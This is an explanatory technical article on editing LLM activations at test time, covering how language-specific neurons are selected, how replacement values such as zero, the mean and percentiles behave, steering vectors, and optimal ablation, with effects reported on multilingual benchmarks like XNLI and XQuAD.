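# Steering language models by editing activations at test time: when it helps zero-shot transfer and when it hurts

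## What is a test-time activation intervention, and what does zero-shot transfer measure?

A test-time activation intervention changes some of a large language model's activations while the model processes an input, and leaves its weights unchanged. The weights are numbers set during training that stay the same for every input. The activations are numbers the model computes from those weights for a particular input, so they differ from sentence to sentence. To intervene, a researcher chooses a location in the network, overwrites or shifts the activation there, and lets the rest of the computation continue from the altered value. Removing the edit restores the original model.

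In *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of the field, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) distinguish between using such edits for diagnosis, to test what a component does, and for steering, to change what the model writes. Steering can switch the language of a reply or suppress toxic text. More ambitiously, it might make a model better at a task, such as answering questions in Hindi. Labelled examples exist mostly in English, and Conneau, Lample and colleagues (2018), in *XNLI*, called it unrealistic to collect them in every language. An edit that needed no Hindi examples and no retraining would be an inexpensive way around this problem.

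### One token through one layer

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each one into a vector, a list of numbers. In the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3, each vector has 4,096 entries and passes through 32 layers (*The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, 2024). Each layer adds something to the vector and passes the result on. This running total is called the residual stream. Course notes from Bau Lab, an interpretability research group, trace the idea to Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021).

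A layer makes two additions. The first comes from attention, which computes how relevant each earlier token is to the current one, takes a weighted mix of information from those tokens, and adds the mix to the current token's stream. This is how the vector for "bank" can come to reflect an earlier mention of a river. The second addition comes from the feed-forward block, which handles each token on its own. If x is the token's vector after attention (leaving out a rescaling step that doesn't matter here), the block computes

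y = W_down(SiLU(W_gate x) * (W_up x))

and adds y to the stream. The three W's are weight matrices, and * multiplies two lists entry by entry. SiLU is the function z × sigmoid(z). It is close to z when z is large and positive and close to zero when z is very negative, with a shallow dip to about −0.28 in between.

The design comes from *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (Shazeer, 2020), which compared several feed-forward blocks of equal size and found that this one and a close variant predicted missing text best. Shazeer had no explanation for the result and credited "divine benevolence". *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?* (2026) still uses the same formula for its Llama-style models.

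To see what a neuron is, take the formula apart. In the Llama model W_gate x and W_up x are each lists of 14,336 numbers. Write a₁, a₂ and so on for the entries of SiLU(W_gate x), u₁, u₂ and so on for the entries of W_up x, and d₁, d₂ and so on for the columns of W_down. Then

y = a₁u₁d₁ + a₂u₂d₂ + … + a₁₄₃₃₆u₁₄₃₃₆d₁₄₃₃₆

Each term is one neuron. Training fixes the vector d, and the input determines a and u, so a neuron can only add some positive or negative multiple of d to the residual stream. The model has 458,752 neurons across its 32 layers.

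Most work on language and neurons takes the gate value a as the neuron's activation. *Language-Specific Neurons* (Tang, Luo and colleagues, 2024) does so, and counts a neuron as active when a is above zero. But the residual stream receives the product of a and u, so overwriting a sets only one of the two factors. The gate value and the product also behaved differently in *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026), where the gate value was positive about a quarter of the time and the product about half the time.

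### Replacing, adding, scaling

We can edit an activation a in three simple ways. Replacement overwrites it with a fixed value c, addition changes it to a + b, and scaling multiplies it by k.

Suppose a neuron's activation is 0.2 on one Hindi sentence, 1.0 on another, and 0.6 on average over a large amount of Hindi text.

| Edit | First sentence | Second sentence | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
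| Replace with c = 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Add b = 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| Scale by k = 2 | 0.4 | 2.0 | 1.6 |

Only replacement (including scaling by zero, which is the same as replacement with zero) erases the difference between the two sentences. Losing that difference probably doesn't hurt the task if the neuron's activation varied only with how typically Hindi the wording was. But if the activation also varied with meaning, such as whether the sentence contained a negation, later layers have to get that information from other neurons.

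The neuron's contribution also depends on the second factor, u. If u is 3 for the first sentence and −1 for the second, then before the edit the neuron adds 0.6 times d for the first sentence and −1.0 times d for the second. With the gate value fixed at 0.6, it adds 1.8 times d and −0.6 times d. The two contributions still differ, but now only because u differs.

The same operation can strengthen or remove a language, depending on c. To strengthen a language, Mondal, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *Language-specific Neurons Do Not Facilitate Cross-Lingual Transfer*, set the neurons associated with it to their mean or 90th percentile activation on Wikipedia text in that language. They also tried zero and the 10th percentile, which should weaken the language. To remove a language, *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification* sets its neurons to their mean over all the other languages.

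### Steering vectors

A steering vector applies addition to the whole residual stream at once. In place of a single number, the edit adds a vector v to the stream at some layer, multiplied by a strength α:

x becomes x + αv

The usual way to compute v, as Zhang and colleagues describe it, uses two sets of prompts, one that elicits a behaviour and one that elicits its opposite. Researchers run the model on both sets, average the residual stream over each, and subtract the second average from the first. If the behaviour is writing in Hindi, the two sets could be Hindi text and English text.

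Adding the same vector αv to every input's activation leaves the difference between any two activations unchanged at the point of the edit: (x₁ + αv) − (x₂ + αv) = x₁ − x₂. Later layers are nonlinear, so they may process the shifted activations quite differently from the originals, especially when α is large.

Adding a constant b to a neuron's product a × u has the same effect as a steering vector along d, because it adds b times d to the stream. A steering vector averaged over prompts can point in any direction, not just along a single neuron's d.

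### What "zero-shot" means

Zero-shot cross-lingual transfer is performance on a task in a language for which the model had no training examples of that task. *On the Cross-lingual Transferability of Monolingual Representations* (Artetxe, Ruder and Yogatama, 2019) describes the standard version, in which a model first learns to predict text in many languages, then trains on a labelled task in English, and is then tested on that task in another language. "Zero" refers only to labelled examples, so the model may well have read a great deal of text in the test language, such as Hindi.

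Transfer of this kind works surprisingly well, but performance drops in the new language. On XNLI, an inference test, Artetxe and colleagues list multilingual BERT, an early multilingual model, at 81.4% in English and 58.3% in Urdu. Part of a gap like this comes from the model's weak Urdu, and part from its failure to apply in Urdu a skill it learned in English, but the score doesn't separate the two. An edit could in principle narrow the gap by improving either one.

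Experiments on test-time edits use two settings. In the first, described above, researchers fine-tune a model on English task data and test it in other languages. Mondal and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and the 12-billion-parameter Mistral Nemo on English examples (100,000 of them for XNLI, a quarter of the training set). They then tested the models in Vietnamese, Hindi, Urdu and Chinese, applying the edits only during the test.

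In the second setting, the model is given a question in a prompt and answers it without any fine-tuning. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification* tested Llama 3.1 8B this way on Belebele, which has 900 multiple-choice reading questions per language. The unedited model scored 47.0%, compared with 25% for guessing at random.

A gain on an untuned model may not carry over to a fine-tuned one. An untuned model can fail because it misreads the instruction, ignores the answer format or replies in the wrong language. An edit that fixes any of these will raise the score without improving the model's understanding of the question. Fine-tuning usually fixes these failures, so an edit to a fine-tuned model has to improve the harder part of the task, and it acts on a network that has already adapted to that task.

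### XNLI, XQuAD and their scores

XNLI tests whether a model can tell if a premise entails a hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither. For example, "You don't have to stay there" entails "You can leave." The model is scored by accuracy, the share of pairs it labels correctly. Crowdworkers wrote one hypothesis per label for each premise, so the labels are balanced and guessing gets 33%. Professional translators translated the English pairs into 14 other languages, giving 2,500 development pairs and 5,000 test pairs in each of the 15 languages.

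Two bilingual annotators who relabelled XNLI samples recovered the official answer 85% of the time in English and 83% in French, so a model in the low eighties has less room to improve than its score suggests. Conneau and colleagues also point out that a classifier that saw only one sentence of each pair had reached 53% on the English dataset that XNLI extends. Words like "no" and "never" signal contradictions in all 15 languages, so a model can score well above the 33% expected by chance without doing much inference.

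Answers are harder to guess correctly on XQuAD, because the model reads a paragraph and a question and must answer by extracting a stretch of text from the paragraph. The dataset has 240 paragraphs and 1,190 questions from SQuAD, an English reading test. Professional translators translated them into ten languages and kept the start and end of each answer marked.

The two standard scores come from *SQuAD* (2016). Exact match is the share of answers identical to a reference answer, ignoring punctuation and articles. F1 gives partial credit for overlapping words. If the reference is "movement of the monsoon trough" and the model answers "monsoon trough", the exact match score is 0. Both of the model's words are in the reference, so precision is 1. They cover two of the reference's four words after "the" is removed, so recall is 0.5. F1 is therefore 2 × 1 × 0.5 / 1.5, or 0.67. On the English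 test set, humans scored 77.0 on exact match and 86.8 on F1, while random guessing scored 1.3 and 4.3.

An edit can affect exact match and F1 differently. If it makes a model add one stray word to every answer, exact match drops to zero even though the model still finds the right place in the text, while F1 stays fairly high.

The size of the test set also matters when differences are small. The standard error is about 0.6 points for an XNLI accuracy near 75% on 5,000 test pairs, and about 1.4 points for an exact-match score near 40 on 1,190 questions. Comparing two versions of a model on the same questions reduces the uncertainty somewhat, but a half-point improvement on either test is still weak evidence of a real difference.

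Perplexity can be measured on plain text, without a task. It is the exponential of the average negative log-probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next, so lower is better. A model that always split its probability evenly among ten tokens, one of them correct, would have a perplexity of 10. Some papers report the average without taking the exponential, and a rise of 1 in that average multiplies perplexity by about 2.7. Tang and colleagues used perplexity on Wikipedia text to measure how setting particular neurons to zero affects a model's ability to predict a language. Perplexity on Hindi text measures how well the model still predicts Hindi, but not whether it can still choose the correct one of three labels for a Hindi sentence pair.

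### Why anyone expected this to work

Tang and colleagues introduced the idea. They selected about 1% of neurons using LAPE, a score that is low when a neuron activates mostly for a few languages. When they zeroed the neurons for one language in Llama 2, perplexity rose mainly in that language and barely changed in most others. They could also influence which language the model replied in by switching such neurons on or off.

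Mondal and colleagues tested whether setting the few neurons that mark a language to their typical values for that language makes a model do tasks better in it. They found no consistent improvement on XNLI and XQuAD. Removing the Hindi neurons' activity hurts performance in Hindi, but this doesn't imply that setting them to typical values will help. On a Hindi input, these neurons are presumably already active at levels that suit the sentence, and the intervention replaces those levels with an average.

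## How are the neurons to be edited chosen?

In experiments on language, researchers usually edit about 1% of a model's neurons or fewer. To choose them, they run text in several languages through the model, record each neuron's activations, and pick the neurons whose activations differ most between languages. There are several ways to measure that difference, and they lead to quite different sets of neurons.

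### LAPE

Tang and colleagues introduced LAPE, a score that uses only the sign of a neuron's gate value. A neuron's firing rate in a language is the share of tokens on which this value is above zero. Tang and colleagues estimated these rates from 100 million tokens of Wikipedia text per language.

Suppose a neuron fires on 40% of Hindi tokens, 5% of English tokens and 5% of French tokens. The three rates, 0.40, 0.05 and 0.05, add up to 0.50. Dividing each by this sum gives shares p of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. LAPE is the entropy of the shares:

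LAPE = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + p₃ ln p₃)

The entropy here is about 0.64 nats (the unit of entropy with natural logarithms). It can range from 0, for a neuron that fires in only one language, to ln 3, or about 1.10, for one that fires equally often in all three.

The division discards the overall level of firing, so a neuron with rates of 4%, 0.5% and 0.5% also scores 0.64, although it's almost always silent. Tang and colleagues therefore also required a neuron's firing rate in at least one language to exceed the 95th percentile of all firing rates in the model. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 this threshold was 51.5%, so the earlier example neuron, which peaks at 40%, would fail despite its low entropy. They then took the 1% of neurons with the lowest LAPE and assigned each one to every language in which its firing rate exceeded the threshold.

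Both cut-offs are arbitrary. *Language Arithmetics* (2025) tried shares from 1% to 5%. *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models* (2025) applies LAPE to programming languages and describes the method as highly dependent on its thresholds.

A "language-specific" neuron can also be shared by several languages. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) points out that such a neuron still qualifies if its entropy is low enough. Tang and colleagues found about 23,000 language-specific neurons in the 70B model, but their counts for the seven languages add up to 34,527, so each neuron belonged to about 1.5 languages on average.

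The result also depends on which languages are compared. Hindi and Marathi both use the Devanagari script, so a neuron that responds to Devanagari will look specific to Hindi when Hindi is compared with English, French and Chinese, but less so once Marathi is included. Mondal and colleagues ran LAPE on two sets of languages, one of them mostly Indian, partly for reasons like this. *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026) uses the more careful term "language-associated".

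Tang and colleagues compared LAPE with three other selection methods by zeroing the neurons or weights each one selected in Llama 2 7B. One selected neurons that fire on more than 95% of a language's tokens. Another applied the entropy formula to average activations instead of firing rates, and the third selected weights by how much they changed during training on each language. None of them confined the rise in perplexity to the intended language as well as LAPE did. With average activations, for example, zeroing the Indonesian neurons also raised perplexity in Spanish.

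GPT-4 also graded the 70B model's written answers from 1 to 10. Zeroing the Chinese neurons lowered the Chinese score from 4.30 to 2.46, while zeroing random neurons lowered it only to 4.18. With the Chinese neurons zeroed, one answer mixed traditional characters with English. Related languages were harder to separate. Zeroing the French neurons lowered the Spanish score from 3.51 to 2.29, almost as far as zeroing the Spanish neurons did (2.01).

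Llama 2 often answered in the wrong language. Raising the activations of each language's neurons largely fixed this but did little to improve the answers. When Tang and colleagues set these neurons to their average activation for the language, the share of Indonesian prompts answered in Indonesian rose from 40% to 99%, while the quality score rose only from 4.16 to 4.28. In Vietnamese, the share rose from 60% to 97% and quality fell slightly, from 3.70 to 3.57.

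### Neurons as language detectors

Kojima, Okimura and colleagues (2024), in *On the Multilingual Ability of Decoder-based Pre-trained Language Models*, measured how well each neuron's activation distinguished one language from the rest. They took 500 texts in each of six languages and averaged each neuron's activation over the tokens of each text. To find French neurons, they sorted all 3,000 texts by a neuron's average activation and checked how close the French texts were to the top.

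The measure is average precision. At each French text in the sorted list, the share of French texts among all texts up to that point is calculated, and these shares are then averaged. If there were only two French texts and they came first and third, the shares would be 1 and 2/3, and the average precision would be 0.83. A perfect French detector scores 1. A neuron unrelated to French scores about 0.17 on this dataset, and one that puts every French text at the bottom scores about 0.09.

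Kojima and colleagues kept the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons and the 1,000 lowest. The lowest-scoring neurons are informative because their activations are unusually low in French. LAPE would rarely select such a neuron, because a neuron that fires in five of six languages has nearly the maximum entropy.

They also counted more things as neurons, listing 1.36 million in Llama 2 7B, where Tang and colleagues count about 352,000. The larger figure matches the total number of outputs from all seven weight matrices in every layer, including those in attention.

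The two methods also give different estimates of how many neurons languages share. In XGLM, a small multilingual model, Kojima and colleagues found that any two languages had less than 5% of their neurons in common, and Chinese and Japanese shared 27 out of 2,000. Tang and colleagues found an overlap of about 25% for the same pair in Llama 2. The models may explain some of this difference, but the scoring alone would produce a gap, because Kojima and colleagues treat Japanese texts as negative examples when searching for Chinese neurons, whereas LAPE allows a neuron to belong to both languages.

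To test the neurons, Kojima and colleagues set each one to its median value in the target language and had the model generate 100 texts without a prompt. An automatic classifier then identified the language of each text. The table shows the percentage of texts in the target language, averaged over six languages.

| Model | No edit | Top 1,000 | Bottom 1,000 | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGLM 564M | 9.3 | 80.3 | 38.5 | 88.3 |
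| BLOOM 1.7B | 12.3 | 55.0 | 59.5 | 92.7 |
| Llama 2 7B | 14.5 | 15.3 | 20.5 | 35.7 |

The edit worked much less well in Llama 2, whose training text was about 90% English. The scores also measure only which language the text is in, not its quality. One published sample from the Spanish edit is a list of South American countries with several repeats.

A translation example is more encouraging. Llama 2 7B repeated the English when asked to translate an English sentence into "a target language". It produced German when the German neurons were overwritten, and French when the French neurons were. The model could presumably translate already, and the edit specified the language that the prompt had left out.

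### The 90th-percentile score

Mondal and colleagues designed an alternative to LAPE so that a neuron's score wouldn't depend on which other languages were compared. Their method scores a neuron by how often its activation in a language exceeds a 90th-percentile threshold, and it assigns the same number of neurons to every language.

The formula as printed compares a neuron's activations in a language with that neuron's own 90th percentile in the same language. By definition, about 10% of values lie above their 90th percentile, so every neuron would score about 0.10 in every language, and a ranking by this score would mostly reflect rounding errors.

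The accompanying text refers to the overall distribution of activations, which could mean two things. If the threshold comes from the neuron's activations pooled over all languages, a high score in Hindi means the neuron is unusually active in Hindi. That would be a sensible measure, but it would depend on which languages were pooled. If the threshold comes from all neurons' activations on Hindi text, the score doesn't depend on other languages, but neurons with large activations in every language, including English, tend to score higher.

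So it's unclear what the neurons in this second set have in common. Mondal and colleagues' results with LAPE neurons don't have this problem and are the better evidence on the effects of editing language-specific neurons.

### Comparing whole distributions

LAPE ignores everything about an activation except its sign. The method in *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* uses the full range of values. For each neuron and each language, it builds a histogram of the gate value over 100,000 tokens. It then measures how much the histograms of each pair of languages overlap:

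overlap(A, B) = ∫ min(p_A(v), p_B(v)) dv

Here p_A(v) is the density of the activation value v in language A. Two identical distributions have an overlap of 1, and two that share no values have an overlap of 0. Suppose a neuron's activations fall into three ranges in these proportions:

| Language | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| French | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
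| Spanish | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The overlap of two languages is the sum of the smaller number in each column. French and Spanish overlap by 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.9. English overlaps with each of them by 0.3.

Next, the method splits the languages into two groups so that the largest overlap between the groups is as small as possible. Here, English goes in one group and French and Spanish in the other, with a largest overlap of 0.3. Either of the other splits would separate French from Spanish, which have an overlap of 0.9. The smaller group becomes the neuron's candidate language set. The method keeps the neuron only if the largest overlap is at or below a threshold, set at the lowest 1% of overlaps in the model. In Llama 3.1 8B the threshold was 0.40, so this would count as an English neuron.

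LAPE could miss this neuron. If all three ranges lie above zero, the neuron fires on every token in every language, so its entropy is at the maximum. If all three lie below zero, it never fires.

In Llama 3.1 8B, the method found 2,972 neurons for single languages and 654 for groups of languages. Replacing the overlap measure with any of three others that compare the shapes of distributions gave nearly the same neurons. Measures that grow with the gap between activations gave a rather different set, and editing that set was less selective.

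#### Damage to the target language

The main experiment set the activations of each language's neurons to their mean over the other six languages and measured the increase in average negative log-probability, the logarithm of perplexity. On Wikipedia text, editing the single-language neurons caused an average increase of 1.20 in the target language, which multiplies perplexity by about 3.3, and only 0.006 in the other languages. The increase per neuron in the target language was 4.9 times that of LAPE's selection on Wikipedia and 5.4 times on a set of translated sentences.

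To test whether the damage depends on which neurons are edited, the experimenters shifted the same number of random neurons in the same layers by the same number of standard deviations. Log-perplexity rose by only 0.013, and on average by the same amount in every language, so the choice of neurons clearly matters.

The two methods selected only 989 neurons in common. Editing these did almost no damage outside the target language. The 3,598 neurons that only LAPE selected were the weakest group, with a rise of 0.10 in the target language and 0.02 elsewhere. For the 1,983 neurons that only the newer method selected, the rises were 0.30 and 0.004.

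Task accuracy in the target language also fell. It dropped by 4.9 points on Belebele's reading questions, compared with 2.8 for LAPE's neurons, and by 9.4 points on MGSM, a set of 250 school mathematics problems per language, compared with 7.0 for LAPE's. Average accuracy in the other languages changed by less than a point.

Distributions also help when neurons are selected using the product of the gate value and the second factor. The sign of this product carries little information because the product is positive equally often in every language. When the experimenters selected neurons using the product but still edited the gate, LAPE's ratio of target damage to other damage fell from 22.8 to 4.5, while the distribution-aware method's ratio fell from 274 to 194.

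#### English and Chinese

Tang and colleagues found 836 English neurons in the 70B Llama 2 and roughly 5,000 to 6,000 for each other language, and they speculated that a dominant language needs fewer. The distributions of gate values in Llama 3.1 8B suggest another explanation. LAPE finds 61 English neurons in that model and the newer method finds 188, most of which are inactive in English and active in the other languages. Of the 188, 70% have a negative average gate value on English text, and the average over all 188 is 0.05 in English and 0.69 in the other languages.

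The sets of neurons differ in how well they switch the output language. To switch the model from English to another language, the experimenters set English neurons to their average in the other languages and the target language's neurons to their average in the target language. When they used the 68 strongest English neurons with negative averages, the output was in the intended language 76% of the time, compared with 15% for the English neurons with positive averages and 1% for LAPE's neurons. For switches into English, LAPE's neurons succeeded 97% of the time and the full negative group 71%.

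By contrast, Chinese had only 27 neurons of its own. It shared another 376 with other languages, mostly with Japanese, which uses many of the same characters. Editing the 27 Chinese neurons raised log-perplexity on Chinese by 0.009, while editing the 232 neurons for the Chinese-Japanese pair raised it by 1.24 on Chinese and 0.92 on Japanese. An edit meant to strengthen Chinese alone would therefore have very few neurons to act on in this model. *Language Arithmetics* also found that related languages share neurons.

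### Does the advantage come from the neurons or from the replacement value?

The comparison of 4.9 to 1 used the same kind of replacement value for both selections, the mean over the other languages. An appendix repeats the test with zero, which is how Tang and colleagues evaluated LAPE. Averaging its results for Llama 3.1 8B over the seven languages gives the following rises in log-perplexity on Wikipedia text in the target language:

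| Neurons | Set to zero | Set to the mean of other languages |
|---|---|---|
| LAPE (4,587) | 0.41 | 0.57 |
| Distribution-aware (2,972) | 0.37 | 1.20 |

When the replacement value is zero, editing the neurons from the newer selection does slightly less total damage than editing LAPE's. It still does more damage per neuron, but the ratio to LAPE's falls from 4.9 to about 2.4, so about half of that per-neuron advantage depends on the replacement value.

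For example, zeroing the 188 English neurons raises log-perplexity by only 0.011, because their values on English text are already close to zero, while setting them to their average in other languages raises it by 1.47. The average is arguably the right value for neurons selected this way, because it makes the later layers' input resemble text in another language, but in that case 4.9 measures the selection method together with a matching edit.

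Some of the language-switching tests vary both the choice of neurons and the replacement value. To suppress the original language, they set LAPE's neurons to zero but the newer method's neurons to the mean of other languages. In switches from other languages into Chinese, Llama 3.1 8B succeeded 65% of the time with LAPE's neurons and 76% with the newer method's single-language and group neurons combined. Either difference could explain a gap of that size.

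The confound probably matters less for switches out of English, because that separate experiment appears to have set both methods' neurons to mean values. Success was still only 0.5% for LAPE, against 86.5% for the newer method. Zeroing LAPE's neurons also did the same negligible damage as setting them to the mean (0.004).

### Where the neurons lie

Language neurons cluster near the two ends of the network. Tang and colleagues found that, in the 70B Llama 2, which has 80 layers, about 7,000 of the 23,000 language neurons were in the second layer. Layers 5 to 47 had about 100 each, and the last four had more than 1,000 each. Kojima and colleagues saw the same concentration in the first and last few layers of XGLM, BLOOM and Llama 2.

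The selected neurons in Llama 3.1 8B are much more concentrated in the later layers. The last eight of its 32 layers hold 67% of LAPE's neurons and 80% of the distribution-aware single-language neurons, while the first four hold 3% and 4%.

To explain this, Tang and colleagues compared the model's internal representations of the same sentence in different languages. These grow more alike over the early layers and diverge again towards the end. They suggest that early layers convert each language into a shared representation, middle layers work mostly on meaning, and late layers turn the result back into words of a particular language. This is consistent with the edits' success at changing the reply language. The edits look less promising for XNLI, where the model has to work out how two sentences relate, because much of that work may be done before the computation reaches the edited neurons.

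### From marking a language to helping with a task

None of these methods uses any information about the task. They compare activations on Hindi text with activations on English text. A more relevant comparison for Hindi XNLI would be between activations on Hindi pairs that the model labels correctly and on those it labels incorrectly. A neuron could separate Hindi from English perfectly but have the same activation on correctly and incorrectly labelled pairs, and then there is no obvious reason why raising its activation would correct the wrong answers.

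The damage experiments only test what happens when a neuron loses its usual values, so they don't show whether boosting it would help. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* treats improving task performance as a separate research problem and cites Mondal and colleagues' negative results on it.

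## What do zero, mean and percentile replacements do to the computation?

Replacing an activation with a constant removes its variation with the input and usually also shifts its average. Every constant removes the same variation, but the shift depends on the constant, so zero, the mean and the percentiles can have quite different effects on the same neuron.

### How far each value moves the activation

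Let a be a neuron's activation on a randomly chosen token, μ its mean, and c the constant that replaces it. The average squared change is

E[(a − c)²] = Var(a) + (μ − c)²

This follows from writing a − c as (a − μ) + (μ − c) and squaring it. The cross term, 2(a − μ)(μ − c), averages to zero because a − μ does.

Var(a) doesn't depend on c, so the average squared change is at least Var(a) whichever constant is used. The other term is zero when c equals the mean, so by this measure the mean changes the activation least. The neuron in the earlier example had activations of 0.2 and 1.0 on two Hindi sentences, which have a mean of 0.6 and a variance of 0.16. Replacing the activation with 0.6 gives an average squared change of 0.16, compared with 0.32 for 1.0 and 0.52 for zero.

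Replacing activations with a percentile far from the middle changes them more, on average, than replacing them with the mean. If the activations follow a normal distribution, the 90th percentile lies 1.28 standard deviations above the mean, and the average squared change is 1 + 1.28², or about 2.64, times the variance. The average squared change is the same for the 10th percentile.

Replacing an activation with its 90th percentile, c, is equivalent to replacing it with its mean, μ, and then adding c − μ. A researcher who hopes to strengthen a language presumably wants only the added amount, but the replacement also deletes the activation's original value as a side effect.

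The formula uses the neuron's mean over the inputs that the edited model will process, whereas Mondal and colleagues took their values from Wikipedia text. If a neuron averages 0.6 on Hindi Wikipedia but 0.9 on Hindi questions, setting its activation to 0.6 instead of 0.9 on those questions adds 0.09 to the average squared change. Mondal and colleagues acknowledge that Wikipedia statistics may not fully capture how the neurons behave on a task.

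### The published values for Llama 3.1

Mondal and colleagues also published the mean and six percentiles of the activations in each language. The table gives their Vietnamese figures for Llama 3.1 8B, with zero added for comparison. The last column shows each value after it passes through SiLU, the nonlinear function in the gate.

| Replacement | Value | After SiLU |
|---|---|---|
| 5th percentile | −0.782 | −0.245 |
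| 10th percentile | −0.671 | −0.227 |
| 25th percentile | −0.484 | −0.185 |
| Mean | −0.260 | −0.113 |
| 75th percentile | −0.049 | −0.024 |
| Zero | 0 | 0 |
| 90th percentile | 0.165 | 0.089 |
| 95th percentile | 0.301 | 0.173 |

The paper defines a neuron as the output of the nonlinear function, but these figures can't all be outputs of SiLU, whose minimum is about −0.278. The 5th, 10th and 25th percentiles are all below that, and so is the Vietnamese mean in Mistral Nemo, −0.399.

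The figures are probably the gate's input, W_gate x, before SiLU. In the table, zero falls between the 75th and 90th percentiles, at roughly the 78th by interpolation, so about 22% of the values are positive. That is close to the rate for the gate in this model, which is positive about a quarter of the time. The product of the gate and the up-projection could also be this negative, but it is positive about half the time.

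#### Zero and the 10th percentile

Zero is therefore a fairly high value for a typical neuron in this model, and replacing the neuron's value with zero raises the gate's input on most tokens. This seems to support Mondal and colleagues' argument that zero isn't a true form of deactivation. They based that argument on task scores, which fell more clearly with the 10th percentile than with zero.

However, the neuron adds a × u × d to the residual stream, so setting the gate value a to zero does remove its contribution, whatever the up-projection u is. With any other fixed gate value, the neuron still adds an amount that varies with u.

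Suppose u is 3 on one token and −1 on another. With the gate fixed at its 90th-percentile value of 0.089, the neuron adds 0.27 times d on the first token and −0.09 times d on the second. With the gate fixed at its 10th-percentile value of −0.227, it adds −0.68 times d and 0.23 times d. These contributions are about 2.5 times as large as those at the 90th percentile and have the opposite sign.

Setting a typical neuron to its 10th percentile therefore makes it write more strongly than setting it to its 90th percentile does, and in the opposite direction, instead of weakening its output. This may be partly why the 10th percentile did more harm than zero. The mean and the 90th percentile also have opposite signs after SiLU, although researchers use both to strengthen a language.

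These conclusions apply to a typical neuron, but the edited neurons aren't typical, because LAPE selects only neurons that fire often in at least one language. A neuron that fires on more than half of Vietnamese tokens has a positive median in Vietnamese, so zero is a low value for it, and its mean may well be positive too. Each figure in the table combines values from all the model's neurons, and the paper doesn't explain how. The table doesn't give separate values for the edited neurons, which would show how much each replacement changed them.

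#### Where the edit is made

The effect of a value also depends on where in the feed-forward block the code writes it. Take the 10th percentile, −0.671:

| Place of the edit | What the neuron adds to the residual stream |
|---|---|
| Before SiLU | −0.227 × u × d |
| After SiLU | −0.671 × u × d |
| After multiplication by u | −0.671 × d on every token |

If the code collects its statistics before SiLU but writes them in after it, the gate takes a value that no input could produce, and the neuron's contribution is about three times as large as intended. Mondal and colleagues' definition of a neuron implies an edit after SiLU, but their statistics appear to come from before it. Anyone who wants to reuse these values or explain the results needs to know where the edit happens, and can check the released code to find out. Zero is the only value in the table that has the same effect in either place.

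The mean has a smaller discrepancy, because "the mean activation" can refer to two different gate values. In the Vietnamese example, averaging the gate's inputs and then applying SiLU gives −0.113. Applying SiLU to each input and then averaging gives about −0.09, if the inputs follow a bell curve with roughly the published spread.

### The constant that harms the output least

The mean changes the gate value least, but later layers receive the product a × u × d. If we want to change this product as little as possible, we should minimise the average of u²(a − c)². The best constant is then

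c = E[u²a] / E[u²]

This is a weighted average of a, with more weight on tokens where u is large, because an error in the gate matters more there.

In the earlier example, the gate was 0.2 when u was 3, and 1.0 when u was −1. Over these two sentences, the weighted average is (9 × 0.2 + 1 × 1.0) / 10, or 0.28. The average squared error in the neuron's contribution, in units of d, is as follows:

| Gate replaced with | Squared change in the gate | Squared change in the contribution |
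|---|---|---|
| Mean (0.6) | 0.16 | 0.80 |
| Zero | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| Weighted average (0.28) | 0.26 | 0.29 |

Zero replacement changes the gate more than three times as much as mean replacement does, but it changes the neuron's contribution less. This won't be true of every neuron, but it shows that mean replacement isn't guaranteed to be better, even at the first step after the edit.

The rest of the network makes the best constant even harder to predict. In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) state that the mean is the best constant for the model's output if the output depends linearly on the activation, with a multiplier independent of the activation, and harm is measured by squared distance. Otherwise, they note, the mean can be an arbitrarily poor choice. The gate fails these conditions when u and a are related, as they are in the example.

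#### Optimal ablation

Li and Janson search for the best constant directly. Ablation is the usual term for replacing part of a network's computation to see what it contributes, and they call their method optimal ablation. It chooses

c* = the value of c that minimises E[L(M(X, c), M(X))]

M(X) is the model's normal prediction on an input X, and M(X, c) is its prediction when the constant c replaces the activation. L is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The search for c usually starts at the mean and adjusts c by gradient descent, without changing the model's weights.

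No replacement that ignores the input can do better than c*, even if it picks a value at random each time. The expected loss of a random replacement is an average of the losses of the constants it might pick, and an average can't be lower than the smallest of them.

Li and Janson divide the harm from replacing an activation into deletion and "spoofing". Deletion is the loss of information that the activation carried about the input. Spoofing occurs when the new value carries false information. This value may make the model process the input as if it were a different one, or it may conflict with the other activations and produce a combination that never occurred in training.

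They illustrate the difference with a classifier that relies on a single activation to tell two inputs apart. It normally gives each input the correct label with a probability of 1. If the classifier lost the activation, a sensible response would be to give each label a probability of 0.5, for a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69. But if the activation from the second input replaces the one from the first, the classifier gives the wrong label a probability of 1, and the loss is infinite.

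Replacing a component's output with any constant deletes the same information, so any harm beyond that of the best constant must come from spoofing. Li and Janson measured this extra harm in GPT-2 small, an early language model, using sentences in which Mary and John go to the store and Mary gives the apple to someone. The model should continue with "John". They replaced the outputs of 156 components, one at a time, covering every attention head and feed-forward block.

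| Replacement | Average loss | Optimal constant's loss as a share of this, for the median component |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 11% |
| Value from another prompt | 0.0559 | 18% |
| Mean | 0.0405 | 33% |
| Optimal constant | 0.0035 | 100% |

Replacing a component with its mean did less harm than replacing it with zero, but the loss was still higher than with the optimal constant, by a factor of nearly 12 on average and three for the median component. Most of the harm from mean replacement therefore came from the inserted value rather than from the missing information.

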